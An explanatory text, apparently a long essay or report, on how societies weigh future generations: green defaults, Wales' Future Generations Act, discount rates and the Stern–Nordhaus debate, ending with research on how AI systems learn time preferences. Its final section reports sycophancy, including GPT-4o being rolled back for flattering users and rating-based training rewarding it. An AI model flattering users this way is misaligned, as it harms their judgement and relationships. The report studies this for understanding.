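A default can also go against what people want. Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert, in *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, compared customers' contracts under an existing green default with the choices people made without a default. The default reduced emissions but also led poorer households to pay more. The company could reduce this harm by charging poorer customers the ordinary price or by asking everyone to choose.

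### Institutions that speak for later people

Wales has tried to make public bodies consider later generations without first changing the public's values. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 sets seven national goals, including a resilient environment and a more equal country. Ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies must set objectives that contribute to these goals and consider long-term needs when making decisions. A Future Generations Commissioner can review what they do and make recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation must publicly explain why, but the Commissioner cannot overrule it.

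Supporters of the Act often point to the M4 relief road, a motorway planned near Newport. The Commissioner opposed it, and in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it although a planning inspector had recommended approval. But Drakeford cited its cost as well as the environmental damage, so he might have rejected it without the Act. The Act has had little effect in the courts. When campaigners tried to use it against a school closure, a High Court judge held that its duties were too general and aspirational to support their case.

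Official reviews have found partial progress. In 2020 the Auditor General for Wales reported that public bodies could give examples of applying the Act but needed to do much more. In 2021 a Welsh parliamentary committee examined the obstacles and criticised short-term funding, which makes it hard for councils to plan beyond the next budget. In *No time to lose* (2025), the Auditor General still did not find the system-wide change that the Act was meant to bring. These reviews mostly examine how public bodies plan and decide. They cannot show how Wales would have developed without the Act, or whether Welsh people now care more about future generations.

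Japan's Future Design movement asks residents to speak for future generations. In its best-known example, residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, met in 2015 to discuss a plan for 2060. Two groups took part as themselves, while two others imagined they were living in 2060 and argued for what residents would want then. Keishiro Hara, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues reported in 2019 that the two kinds of group had clearly different priorities. When the groups negotiated a joint plan, more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the groups speaking for the residents of 2060.

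There were only four small groups, so some of the difference between them could be due to who was in them. The organisers had also told half the participants to argue for the future, so their doing so was expected. The more useful finding is that residents speaking for the present accepted so many of the others' proposals. As with an essay written just before a binding vote, the result can last even if the residents' concern for the future fades, provided the town carries out the plan.

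The Welsh Commissioner and the residents of Yahaba could influence decisions but not bind anyone. In the games described earlier, votes reliably protected later players only when everyone had to obey the result. A fishing town that wanted to protect its future residents in a similar way could let current residents speak for the people of 2060 before a vote on catch limits, and then enforce the winning limits.

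### Education, persuasion and manipulation

Even if a government could move people's values towards sustainability, it might have no right to do so. The argument from autonomy is that people should be free to form their own aims, and that a government exists to serve those aims. A democratic version of this argument is that voters judge a government by what they want, so a government that changes what they want can create its own approval.

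Mattauch and colleagues say they do not want to undermine this freedom, but point out that policies change preferences whether or not anyone intends it. People get used to driving if their city builds motorways, and to trams if it builds tram lines. If the public never discusses these effects, companies and other interest groups will shape people's preferences for their own benefit. Governments combined information with taxes and bans in the campaigns against smoking and drink-driving, and many people now approve of the resulting change in attitudes.

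This reply shows that governments cannot avoid influencing values, but not that every kind of influence is acceptable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes that an attempt to influence people is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection. By that standard, a school can teach children how fish stocks collapse, and what a catch limit costs fishing families, without manipulating them. If it shows frightening pictures, leaves out the costs and marks down pupils who disagree, it manipulates them, even if everything it tells them is true.

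Other cases are less clear. The letters and essays in the persuasion trials prompted people to reflect, but only on considerations that favoured the future. A green default works largely because people do not reflect, so it is more open to objection than a campaign that gives reasons, although customers can easily opt out. The company can make the default fairer by telling customers about it, including its price and how to opt out. If the default works only when customers don't know about it, they have good reason to object.

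If people are asked afterwards whether they are glad that their values changed, they will judge by their new values. Residents of the tram city may be glad that they learned to like trams, and residents of the motorway city equally glad that they learned to like driving, so their answers cannot settle which city made the better choice. The same difficulty arises with AI systems that change what their users want.

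The problem also appears in the mathematical model of carbon taxes, where a consumer can become more satisfied by coming to prefer whatever is cheap. If pollution is untaxed and polluting goods are cheaper, a government that cared only about satisfying preferences might therefore teach people to like polluting goods. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) conclude that governments need another standard when policies change preferences, and suggest judging a policy by substantive features of people's lives or by their more fundamental preferences. Health is a plausible example of both, since a person who comes to like driving usually still wants to be healthy.

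This standard also helps with people not yet born. Their values will depend partly on what present people build and teach, so asking the public today can't show what they will want. But they will almost certainly need food, health and a tolerable climate, whatever else they come to value. A government can protect those things without deciding what later people should believe, and it can let present voters challenge its policies.

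## Whether people's impatience should decide how much future people count

A government that wants future people to have food, health and a tolerable climate still has to decide how much people today should give up for that. Many governments use a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which they reduce the value of future public benefits when comparing them with present costs. They could base this rate on how people save and borrow, or on a moral view of how much future people should count. In the fishing town, a difference of one percentage point in the discount rate can determine whether anyone will still be fishing in 21 years.

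### Two plans for the lake

Under Plan A, the town catches 10 units of fish a year for 20 years, and then the lake is empty. Under Plan B, it catches 6 units a year for ever. If each catch comes at the end of the year, the plans are worth the following at a discount rate r:

Plan A = 10 × (1 − (1 + r)^−20) ÷ r

Plan B = 6 ÷ r

| Rate | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 148.8 | 200 | B |
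| 4% | 135.9 | 150 | B |
| 5% | 124.6 | 120 | A |
| 7% | 105.9 | 85.7 | A |

The plans are equal when the discount rate r satisfies (1 + r)^20 = 2.5, or about 4.7%. At 5%, the extra 4 units a year that residents catch under Plan A are worth 49.8, while the 6 units a year that everyone after them loses forever are worth only 45.2.

A town could choose Plan A without being indifferent to later residents. Suppose it can earn 5% a year after inflation. Each year for 20 years, it catches 10 units of fish, eats 6, sells the other 4 and invests the money. The fund is then worth about 132 units, and the interest buys 6.6 units a year for ever. Later residents do better than under Plan B, and nobody before them does worse. At 4%, the interest would buy only 4.8 units a year. The return needed to buy exactly 6 is again 4.7%.

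This is a good reason to compare public projects with market returns, but it holds only if the town saves the money and later residents leave the fund intact. If the first residents eat all 10 units, Plan A still scores higher at 5%, even though everyone after year 20 gets nothing. Later residents might also want a living lake, which the fund may be unable to buy back.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists often build a social discount rate from a formula that goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

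r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is pure time preference, the part of discounting that depends only on the date, and it is the only term that represents impatience. The yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the good an extra unit does for them, and if η is 2, it cuts that good to a quarter.

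The formula follows from assuming that an extra unit of consumption does good in proportion to C^−η for someone who consumes C. When C grows by g a year, that good shrinks by about ηg a year, and pure time preference reduces its weight by a further ρ a year. With ρ at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the discount rate is 2.5%. If people were getting poorer by 1% a year, the rate would be −0.5%, and a fish in the future would count for more than a fish today.

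Uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate, because an extra unit of consumption is especially valuable if later people turn out to be poor. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard correction, which subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ² from the rate, where σ² is the variance of growth. It cites an estimate that this correction averages about one percentage point worldwide.

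### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed Nicholas Stern's review of climate change for the British government. Stern used a rate of 1.4% and called for strong, early cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus used a long-run rate of about 4.5% and favoured cuts that start small and grow. The table's growth rate for Nordhaus is the one that gives 4.5% when combined with his other two values.

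| | ρ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% |

At Stern's rate, preventing £1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about £249,000 today. At Nordhaus's, it is worth about £12,000.

The two rates differ by 3.1 percentage points. Pure time preference accounts for 1.4 points and ηg for the rest, so more than half of the gap is about how rich later people will be and how much less they will benefit from an extra pound.

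The two men also chose ρ in different ways. Stern took a prescriptive position, basing the rate on moral argument. He thought that a later date was no reason to give someone's welfare less weight, and set ρ at 0.1% a year only to account for the chance that humanity will die out, which comes to nearly 10% over a century. Nordhaus took a descriptive position and chose values of ρ and η that together matched the returns people earn on investments. But a market return can't determine ρ by itself. Nordhaus could have kept Stern's 0.1%, raised η to about 2.9 and still arrived at 4.5%.

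### Agreement on 2%

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, and 185 gave numerical answers. Their recommended discount rates for very long-term public projects ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable.

They agreed much less about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, and 38% chose a value between 0% and 0.1%, but the median was 0.5%, the average 1.1% and the highest 8%. Welfare a century from now counts 61% as much as welfare today at a rate of 0.5%, and about a third as much at 1.1%.

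These opinions had surprisingly little influence on the rates the economists recommended. Economists whose ρ was one percentage point higher recommended rates only about a third of a point higher. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own values into the Ramsey rule, the results averaged 3.5%, well above the average recommendation of 2.3%. Many economists commented that the simple rule leaves out uncertainty or the growing scarcity of natural goods. Those who mentioned scarcity recommended rates about one point lower than the others.

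Eighty percent of respondents thought that both market returns and justice towards future generations should affect the rate. On average, they gave justice 62% of the weight.

*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) found that a 2% rate also has strong support among philosophers who work on discounting. The sample was small, with 29 people according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. When the researchers put the experts' views into an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, the resulting policies were in line with the United Nations climate targets.

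Advisers who agree on a discount rate may disagree if circumstances change. Suppose two advisers both use an η of 1 and arrive at a rate of 2%, one with no pure time preference and expected growth of 2%, the other with pure time preference of 1% and expected growth of 1%. If both came to expect no growth, the first would recommend 0% and the second 1%. The first would then give a benefit 200 years away more than seven times as much weight as the second would.

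### The rates governments use

Until recently, the British Treasury used a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project. This was the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for the risk of catastrophe, and 2% for growth, with η at 1. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury would lower the rate, and the University of York (2026) gives the new headline rate as 3%.

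The change followed Freeman and Groom's independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). They left ρ at 0.5%, lowered assumed growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of rare economic disasters. That gives 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They then added 1 percentage point because most public projects produce smaller benefits when the economy does badly. For later years they recommended lower rates, falling to 2.25% between years 76 and 125.

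So the lower British rate does not mean that the review gave later people's welfare more weight. Freeman and Groom acknowledged that some theories of welfare require ρ to be zero, but kept 0.5% based on expert opinion and limited evidence. They also recommended that analysts stop recalculating very long projects with ρ at zero and instead publish the undiscounted benefits over time, so that people could discuss fairness between generations separately.

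Under 2003 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, US agencies are supposed to calculate results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects what savers earn on government bonds, and the 7% rate reflects the average pre-tax return on private capital. The Biden administration replaced both with 2% in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to restore the 2003 version. An agency assessing the lake would favor Plan B at 3% and Plan A at 7%. Under the 2003 guidance, agencies can also add a calculation at a lower rate when a project affects future generations.

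### The case for using people's own preferences

On the descriptive view, a government should use its citizens' judgement about how to weigh the present against the future, because it is spending their money. If they would rather have better hospitals now than a slightly cooler climate in 2150, an economist who sets ρ at zero overrules them because of a moral theory that many of them reject. Nordhaus accused economists of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire" when they claim to know the right rate.

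The other main argument is consistency, and the fund example shows why it is persuasive. If a country accepts a 2% return on a sea wall when it could earn 5% on something equally safe, it leaves later people poorer than they could have been. But this argument depends on r, the return on alternatives, and a government that gave all generations equal weight would have the same reason to choose the 5% investment.

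The argument that bears on ρ is respect for citizens, and it is strongest when someone trades off parts of her own life. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) compares impatience to supporting a basketball team. Neither preference has a deeper justification, but both count if what matters is satisfying people's preferences. The post points out that this reasoning fails across generations, because the person who would rather have the benefit now is not the person who would have received it later.

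A descriptivist could reply that citizens also have preferences about future people, and that a government should use those. The surveys about saving lives were meant to measure these preferences, but a life 100 years from now counted for between about 2% and 86% as much as a present life, depending on the question. Some respondents also considered their own safety, and Cropper and Portney acknowledged in a 1992 article for Resources for the Future that people might therefore question using the results for public decisions.

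The descriptive approach doesn't necessarily favour the present, either. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues argue in *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, using house prices, that long-run climate benefits should be discounted at less than 2.6%, although the later replication weakened that evidence.

### The case for setting pure time preference near zero

If ρ is 2%, one life now counts for as much as 20,000 lives in 500 years. By the same reasoning, someone in 1526 should have let 19,000 of us die to save one of his neighbours. Few people would accept that, and the calculation treats us differently from his neighbour only because we live later.

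People don't choose when they are born, and being born later doesn't make pain hurt less. Ramsey and the economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod thought each generation's well-being should count equally. All three worked in the utilitarian tradition, which aims for the greatest total welfare, but the conclusion doesn't depend on utilitarianism. In *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta*, a talk on his paper about kinship, Mogensen notes that pure time preference was also rejected by John Rawls, perhaps the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the last century.

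As earlier sections described, pure time preference is hard to isolate in experiments. The philosopher Craig Callender claims the argument from arbitrariness needs pure time preferences to exist. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* denies this. If a date alone is no reason to care less about something, that remains true even if no one has ever cared less for that reason alone.

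People not yet born also cannot vote or bargain, so it is hard to defend ρ as the result of a fair democratic choice. The residents of 2176 cannot object to Plan A or try to win the next election, as the losing minority can when a majority votes for a tax to pay for hospitals.

This doesn't give economists the authority to choose ρ either. It supports assigning someone to speak for later residents, as Yahaba did, and showing voters what each plan would leave those residents, without discounting.

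### Distance in time or between people

Partiality could be a better reason for discounting. Most people think a mother may do more for her daughter than for a stranger, and perhaps a generation may do more for its children than for people living 500 years from now. Mogensen asks whether kinship would require people to discount or merely permit it.

Relatedness halves with each generation, so with 25 years between generations it falls by about 2.7% a year at first. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that such ties eventually become so weak that they can't weaken further, and therefore can't justify a constant discount rate. He also thought that partiality doesn't excuse grave harm. For example, a father may feed his own children first, but he may not poison a stranger's well to save his family money.

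In an article published online in 2023 in *Politics, Philosophy and Economics*, Greene argues that pure time preference is the wrong thing to debate in trade-offs between different people. He claims that people favour those they feel close to, that social closeness is a better moral reason than time for giving future people less weight, and that researchers can now measure closeness well enough to use it in economic analysis instead of pure time preference.

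If the fishing-town resident gives any stranger half the weight of a neighbour, strangers in 100 and 200 years both count for half. With a pure time preference of 1% a year, they would count for 37% and 14%, and those further in the future would count for even less. Her rule would also apply to strangers alive today, so a government that adopted it for climate policy would have to explain why it did or didn't discount living foreigners in the same way.

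The evidence for the descriptive half of his argument is good but incomplete, since Law and colleagues found that impatience also helped to predict how students weighed future generations. Even if people are socially biased, it doesn't follow that a government should be. For example, an official who favours their own relatives is corrupt, even though the same partiality is admirable in a parent.

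### What people would save together

A person's private saving may also understate what she wants for future people, as the economists Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin pointed out in the 1960s. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and each unit of fish a resident leaves in the lake produces 2 units for strangers in the next century. One resident gives every stranger, living or future, a fifth of the weight she gives herself.

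If she alone leaves one unit of fish, she loses 1 unit and values the strangers' gain at 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so she catches the fish. The town then votes on a rule that would make everyone leave one unit. Under the rule, she loses 1 unit and values her 999 neighbours' loss at 199.8, for a total loss of 200.8. Later people gain 2,000 units, which she values at 400, so she votes for the rule.

Her preferences are the same in both cases. An economist who watched her fish alone would conclude that she requires at least 5 later units for each one she gives up, yet as a voter she accepts anything above 1.004. The two figures differ because she weighs her own loss five times as heavily as a stranger's, and under the rule almost all of the loss falls on people she weighs the same as the beneficiaries.

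The argument is weaker if most of what she saves goes to her own children. If she cared about them as much as herself, she would save at any return above 1, even without a rule. Market rates could then be a fair guide to how much she wants to leave them, but they would still be a poor guide to how much she wants to leave strangers, who receive most of the benefit of a healthy lake. The games with successive groups give some support to Sen and Marglin's argument, since more players chose restraint when a vote would bind everyone. Descriptivists can accept all this if they infer citizens' preferences from votes on shared sacrifices as well as from private saving.

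### Whether equal weight demands too much

Kenneth Arrow, who shared the 1972 Nobel prize in economics, objected that with no pure time preference, present people would have to save an unreasonable share of what they produce. A simple model shows the problem. If all income comes from capital that earns a return r for ever, the savings rate that maximises welfare over time is

share of income saved = (1 − ρ ÷ r) ÷ η

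| At a 4% return | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1% | 97.5% | 49% | 33% |
| ρ = 1.5% | 62.5% | 31% | 21% |

The economist Partha Dasgupta criticized the Stern Review because, with its values for ρ and η, people would live on 2.5% of their income so that their descendants could be enormously rich. But the table shows that η matters as much as ρ. Someone who finds it unfair for poor generations to save for rich ones can raise η without giving anyone's welfare less weight. The model also leaves out wages and new technology. If inventions will make later people richer anyway, present people have less reason to save for them.

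The lake is a harder case. Suppose the town could stop fishing for 20 years and then catch 6.1 units a year forever instead of 6. Without discounting, the residents would lose 120 units, and the extra 0.1 a year would outweigh that loss after 1,200 years. Stern's discount rate of 0.1% a year for the risk of extinction reverses the result, because the loss is then worth 119 units and the gain 98. But if the gain were 0.13 units a year instead of 0.1, it would again justify 20 years without fish.

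Parfit gave a more convincing reply. If no generation has a duty to make such a sacrifice, we should say so directly and limit what morality can demand. A discount rate is a poor substitute for that limit because it also reduces the weight of harms that present people inflict. The town's residents may be entitled to refuse 20 years without fish for a tiny gain to others, but that wouldn't entitle them to bury leaking waste that will kill people in 2526. At a discount rate of 2% a year, those deaths would hardly count.

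Arrow thought that people may give some priority to themselves and their own generation. This is compatible with Parfit's reply, because a limit on how much they must sacrifice lets them do so while still counting later people's welfare in full.

### If humanity ended soon after one's own death

These arguments all treat later people's welfare as something that present people have to make sacrifices for. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asked how much present people's own lives depend on other people living after them. He imagined learning that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after you die. In a second version, which he took from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile, so no one new is born.

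Scheffler expected many people to lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist might see little reason to start work on a cancer treatment that would take 50 years to develop. Campaigning for better laws or writing history might also seem pointless, and he suspected that even some ordinary pleasures would fade. He noted that everyone now alive will die anyway, and most people live with that knowledge quite calmly. He concluded that, in this respect, it matters more to us that people we will never meet are born than that we or those we love survive.

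His conclusion rests on a prediction about how people would react. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that music, friendship, the relief of pain and much else would keep their value. Even so, people whose work takes longer than a lifetime would probably be affected.

If Scheffler is even partly right, impatience is a poor summary of what people want. In the lake calculation, a 5% discount rate makes everything after year 20 worth less than 4 extra units a year before then. A resident who chose Plan A on that basis might still be devastated to learn that nobody would live in the town after her. Comparing the plans involves trading off small amounts of fish, whereas Scheffler asks her to imagine losing every later person at once.

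It is less clear whether this value is self-regarding. The scientist may value later people only as a means of giving her own work a point. Scheffler answers that she wants people to be free of cancer, which is not a wish about herself, and that her distress comes from losing something she values outside her own life. In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argued that people have reasons of love and reciprocity, as well as moral duty, to care about those who come after them.

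The thought experiment does not distinguish well between these readings, because it removes later people altogether. Successors who are poor and ill could still finish the scientist's cancer research, so a better test would keep humanity and her project going in both cases and vary only how well later people live. If she would give up something to improve their lives even with her own work safe, she would care about their welfare for its own sake. Comparing her answers for people 50 and 500 years away could then show whether her concern fades with distance, which Scheffler's version cannot do.

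## How AI systems learn and show time preferences

An AI system can make trade-offs over time without its developers ever choosing a discount rate. For example, it may give a student an answer instead of a hint, or advise someone to spend rather than save. Its training shapes these trade-offs, and much of that training depends on how people react to individual answers. When a government sets a discount rate, by contrast, it usually publishes the rate, so citizens can object.

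### Training on people's ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This teaches it to continue a document, but not to be helpful to someone who asks a question. Developers then use learning from human feedback. They have the model write two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, they train a separate program, called a reward model, to give each answer a score. In the standard version, the scores of answers A and B predict how often people will prefer A:

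chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Suppose an apprentice bookkeeper asks for help with the month's accounts. Answer A completes them, while answer B explains the method and leaves her to finish. If 70% of raters prefer A, the reward model should score A about 0.85 higher than B, and training will make answers like A more common. Whether the apprentice can do the accounts alone a year later doesn't affect this gap, because the raters chose before that could be known.

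Raters can prefer a response because they expect it to help the user more in the long run, and developers can instruct them to consider this. But the raters are guessing at the later effect, and nobody checks whether they were right.

### Harm that a single rating misses

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this is a general flaw in how developers align AI systems. People like answers that save effort, comfort them or make them feel capable, so training on ratings encourages such answers. Over months of use, these answers could weaken people's skills and their trust in their own judgement, and make human relationships seem tiring by comparison. Each conversation might deserve its high rating, so developers would never see the problem in the ratings.

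Denton and colleagues add that training a model on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, makes it less dependent on ratings, but that answers are still mostly judged one at a time.

Some harms might not show up even in ratings users gave years later. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI help made individual writers more creative but their work more alike. Every writer could remain satisfied with the help while readers had less variety.

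Much of the evidence concerns the effects of using AI, regardless of why the system behaves as it does. For example, the paper cites a year-long study by Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026) in which cancer specialists became more productive with AI but gradually lost expertise. That might happen with any tool that does part of a specialist's work well, even if its developers never used ratings. People who rely on calculators also get less practice at arithmetic.

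Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly. Training a model on such ratings would therefore reward the behaviour that did the harm. But the experiments measured people's intentions soon after the conversation, so they don't show that the harm builds up over time.

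There is also some evidence that training turns such ratings into behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. OpenAI believed that this, together with other changes, had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Because the changes were made together, the episode supports the argument but does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

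Denton and colleagues do not claim that training is the only cause. They acknowledge that it is hard to attribute a change in someone's life to a model's behaviour when so many other things could have caused it. They also report benefits, such as less chronic loneliness among AI companion users who already have moderate social networks. To test the causal claim, researchers could train one version of a model on immediate ratings and another on ratings that users give months later, then randomly assign people to the two versions and compare their skills and relationships after a year. The studies of specialists and of sycophancy did not make this comparison. The case that ratings miss some later harm is strong, but nobody knows how much of that harm comes from training on ratings.

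### A value or a lapse

Developers can also learn what people value from what they do, but the same choice can have more than one explanation. Suppose an app offers a woman a funny video, which she would enjoy now, or a language lesson, which would benefit her later, and she picks the video. She may value the video more, or she may value the lesson more but have given in to temptation.

A system can represent the second possibility by including β, the measure of present bias from the experiments on impatience. The table shows two sets of invented values, each of which explains her choice if we assume no other discounting.

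| Explanation | Value of video | Value of lesson | β | Choice for tonight | Choice for next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values the video more | 10 | 8 | 1 | Video (10 against 8) | Video (10 against 8) |
| She gives in to temptation | 10 | 12 | 0.75 | Video (10 against 9) | Lesson (7.5 against 9) |

The app can distinguish the two explanations by asking her to choose for next week. Suppose it initially treats them as equally likely, and that people act in line with their values 90% of the time. If she schedules the lesson, the odds become nine to one in favour of temptation. A second such choice would raise them to 81 to one.

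If the app only has data on choices about tonight, it can't tell the explanations apart, however much of that data it has. She would also pick the video if the lesson were worth 19 to her and β were 0.5, since the lesson's discounted value of 9.5 would still be less than the video's 10.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) introduced this approach, with hyperbolic discounting instead of β. In one example, a simulated person walks through a town that has a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. He ignores the nearer branch, sets off for the café, and ends up at the branch he passes on the way. If he had wanted doughnuts all along, he would have gone to the nearer branch. A system that allows for inconsistency can infer that he wanted to eat at the café and gave in to temptation when he got close to the doughnuts.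 Someone who foresaw the temptation might take a longer route to avoid the shop, which would also reveal what he wanted. People shown the same kinds of choices also explained them by systematic departures from good planning.

What a system infers about a person's preferences depends on what it assumes about how people go wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how she fails to act on them. Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The woman with the app might have watched the video instead of taking her scheduled lesson because she'd had a hard day at work, but a system that models only β would record this as present bias.

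Even if the system estimates β correctly, the inconsistency it finds may not be a mistake. Calling the video a lapse assumes that her plan deserves more authority than her later choice. That assumption is often reasonable, but someone who schedules a lesson for every evening may have forgotten how much she needs to rest.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies have faced this problem longer than chatbot makers have. Many rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply or share. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether such ranking gives people what they say they want. They compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each user with the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked users about both.

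The algorithm showed more tweets that expressed anger and hostility towards political opponents, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, so engagement was a poor guide to what they said they wanted to read about politics.

This does not show that present bias was the cause. Someone may reply to an infuriating tweet because she thinks it needs an answer, not because she is tempted. The users may also have wanted to appear more fair-minded in a survey than they are. Ranking by their stated preferences reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more posts that they already agreed with.

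Companies have tried to look further ahead by measuring whether users keep coming back. Denton and colleagues point out that this can make addiction and other long-term harms worse, because people also return to things they can't give up. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, models a platform that aims to benefit its users but observes only their behaviour. In the model, some users have long sessions but get little from them. Changes to the platform can also raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit. Even with a longer record of the same behaviour, the platform would not detect the problem in time.

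### Patient answers to a questionnaire

On the usual questionnaire, models look more patient than people, even though training on momentary approval might be expected to make them impatient. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, then estimated k, the daily discount rate in the hyperbolic formula.

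| Group | k per day | What $80 in 100 days is worth today |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $64 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | $35 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $23 |

For example, the $80 is worth 80 ÷ 1.16, or about $69, today at k = 0.0016, and 80 ÷ 2.3, or about $35, at the control group's k of 0.013. A person with the control group's k would therefore take $50 today, while the models would wait for the $80.

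The human figures come from an earlier study of heroin patients, so the controls do not represent people in general. Three different models got the same score, probably because 27 fixed questions measure patience only coarsely.

It's also unclear where the models' patience comes from, because the test did not compare models before and after they learned from feedback. The models could have picked up patient answers from financial advice in their training text, or raters may have approved of patient answers because they sound sensible. If raters did, a model can learn to recommend patience even from people who judge its answers in seconds.

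The two Qwen3 models, made by Alibaba and small by current standards, looked less patient under a different test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's choice changed. For Qwen3-4B, the median k rose from 0.0025 to 0.018. At that rate, $80 in 100 days is worth $29 today, so the model looks less patient than the human controls.

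The researchers found a switching point for Qwen3-8B in only 8 of the 27 questions. They did not report this closer test for Claude or Gemini, so it is unknown whether it would support the 0.0016 figure.

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering produced stranger results. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week. It also turned down a later payment of $85, citing inflation among its reasons. In another case, its written reasoning favored taking $14 today, but its final answer was to wait. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to play a heroin patient, it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately, reasoning that waiting might help with impulse control. It seems to have repeated a familiar story about recovery rather than compared the two sums.

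### Orderly curves and disorderly choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices follow any consistent rule. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum were $1,500 after a year, for instance, money a year away would count for two-thirds as much as money now.

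GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbola and did not fit a constant discount rate. Among the models analysed, larger ones fitted a hyperbola better. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that large models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the curve does not establish that, because a hyperbola can also be steep. With k = 1 per month, money 60 months away is worth less than 2% of the same sum today. They also excluded models without consistent discount curves from the main analysis, so the result describes only models that had them.

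Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found much less consistent time preferences. They tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on sums of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. Anyone who discounts the future should want a larger premium for a longer wait. Most of the models did not show this pattern, and Qwen3-4B accepted a smaller premium for a longer delay. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, although its implied discounting depended on whether it reasoned before answering.

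Size may explain part of the disagreement, since most of the models Tak and colleagues tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. But GPT-4o looked orderly in one study and erratic in another. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models choices between small sums a few weeks apart, and GPT-4o's answers to the same question were scattered. The sums were about 20 cents, compared with $1,000 in the other study, and the model had to name the question at which it would switch from one option to the other instead of making each choice separately. Either difference could have affected its answers.

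Mazyaki and colleagues also told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Their method could record discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so a model that fully followed both instructions would shift by 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini came close to that. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more heavily when told to be future-oriented. Telling a model that it was a person in Iran, Europe or the United States did not clearly change any model's discounting. An assistant that cannot adjust to an explicit instruction is unlikely to adjust to a user's long-term goals.

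Newer models seem more coherent. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured patience and included two checks on whether the answers were meaningful. The first tested whether a model's choices were consistent with each other. The second tested whether the model could solve the same kind of problem when given a single clear goal, because its choices can't reflect a preference if it can't do the arithmetic. Most of the recently released models did well on both, and 36 variations in the wording had little effect on measured patience.

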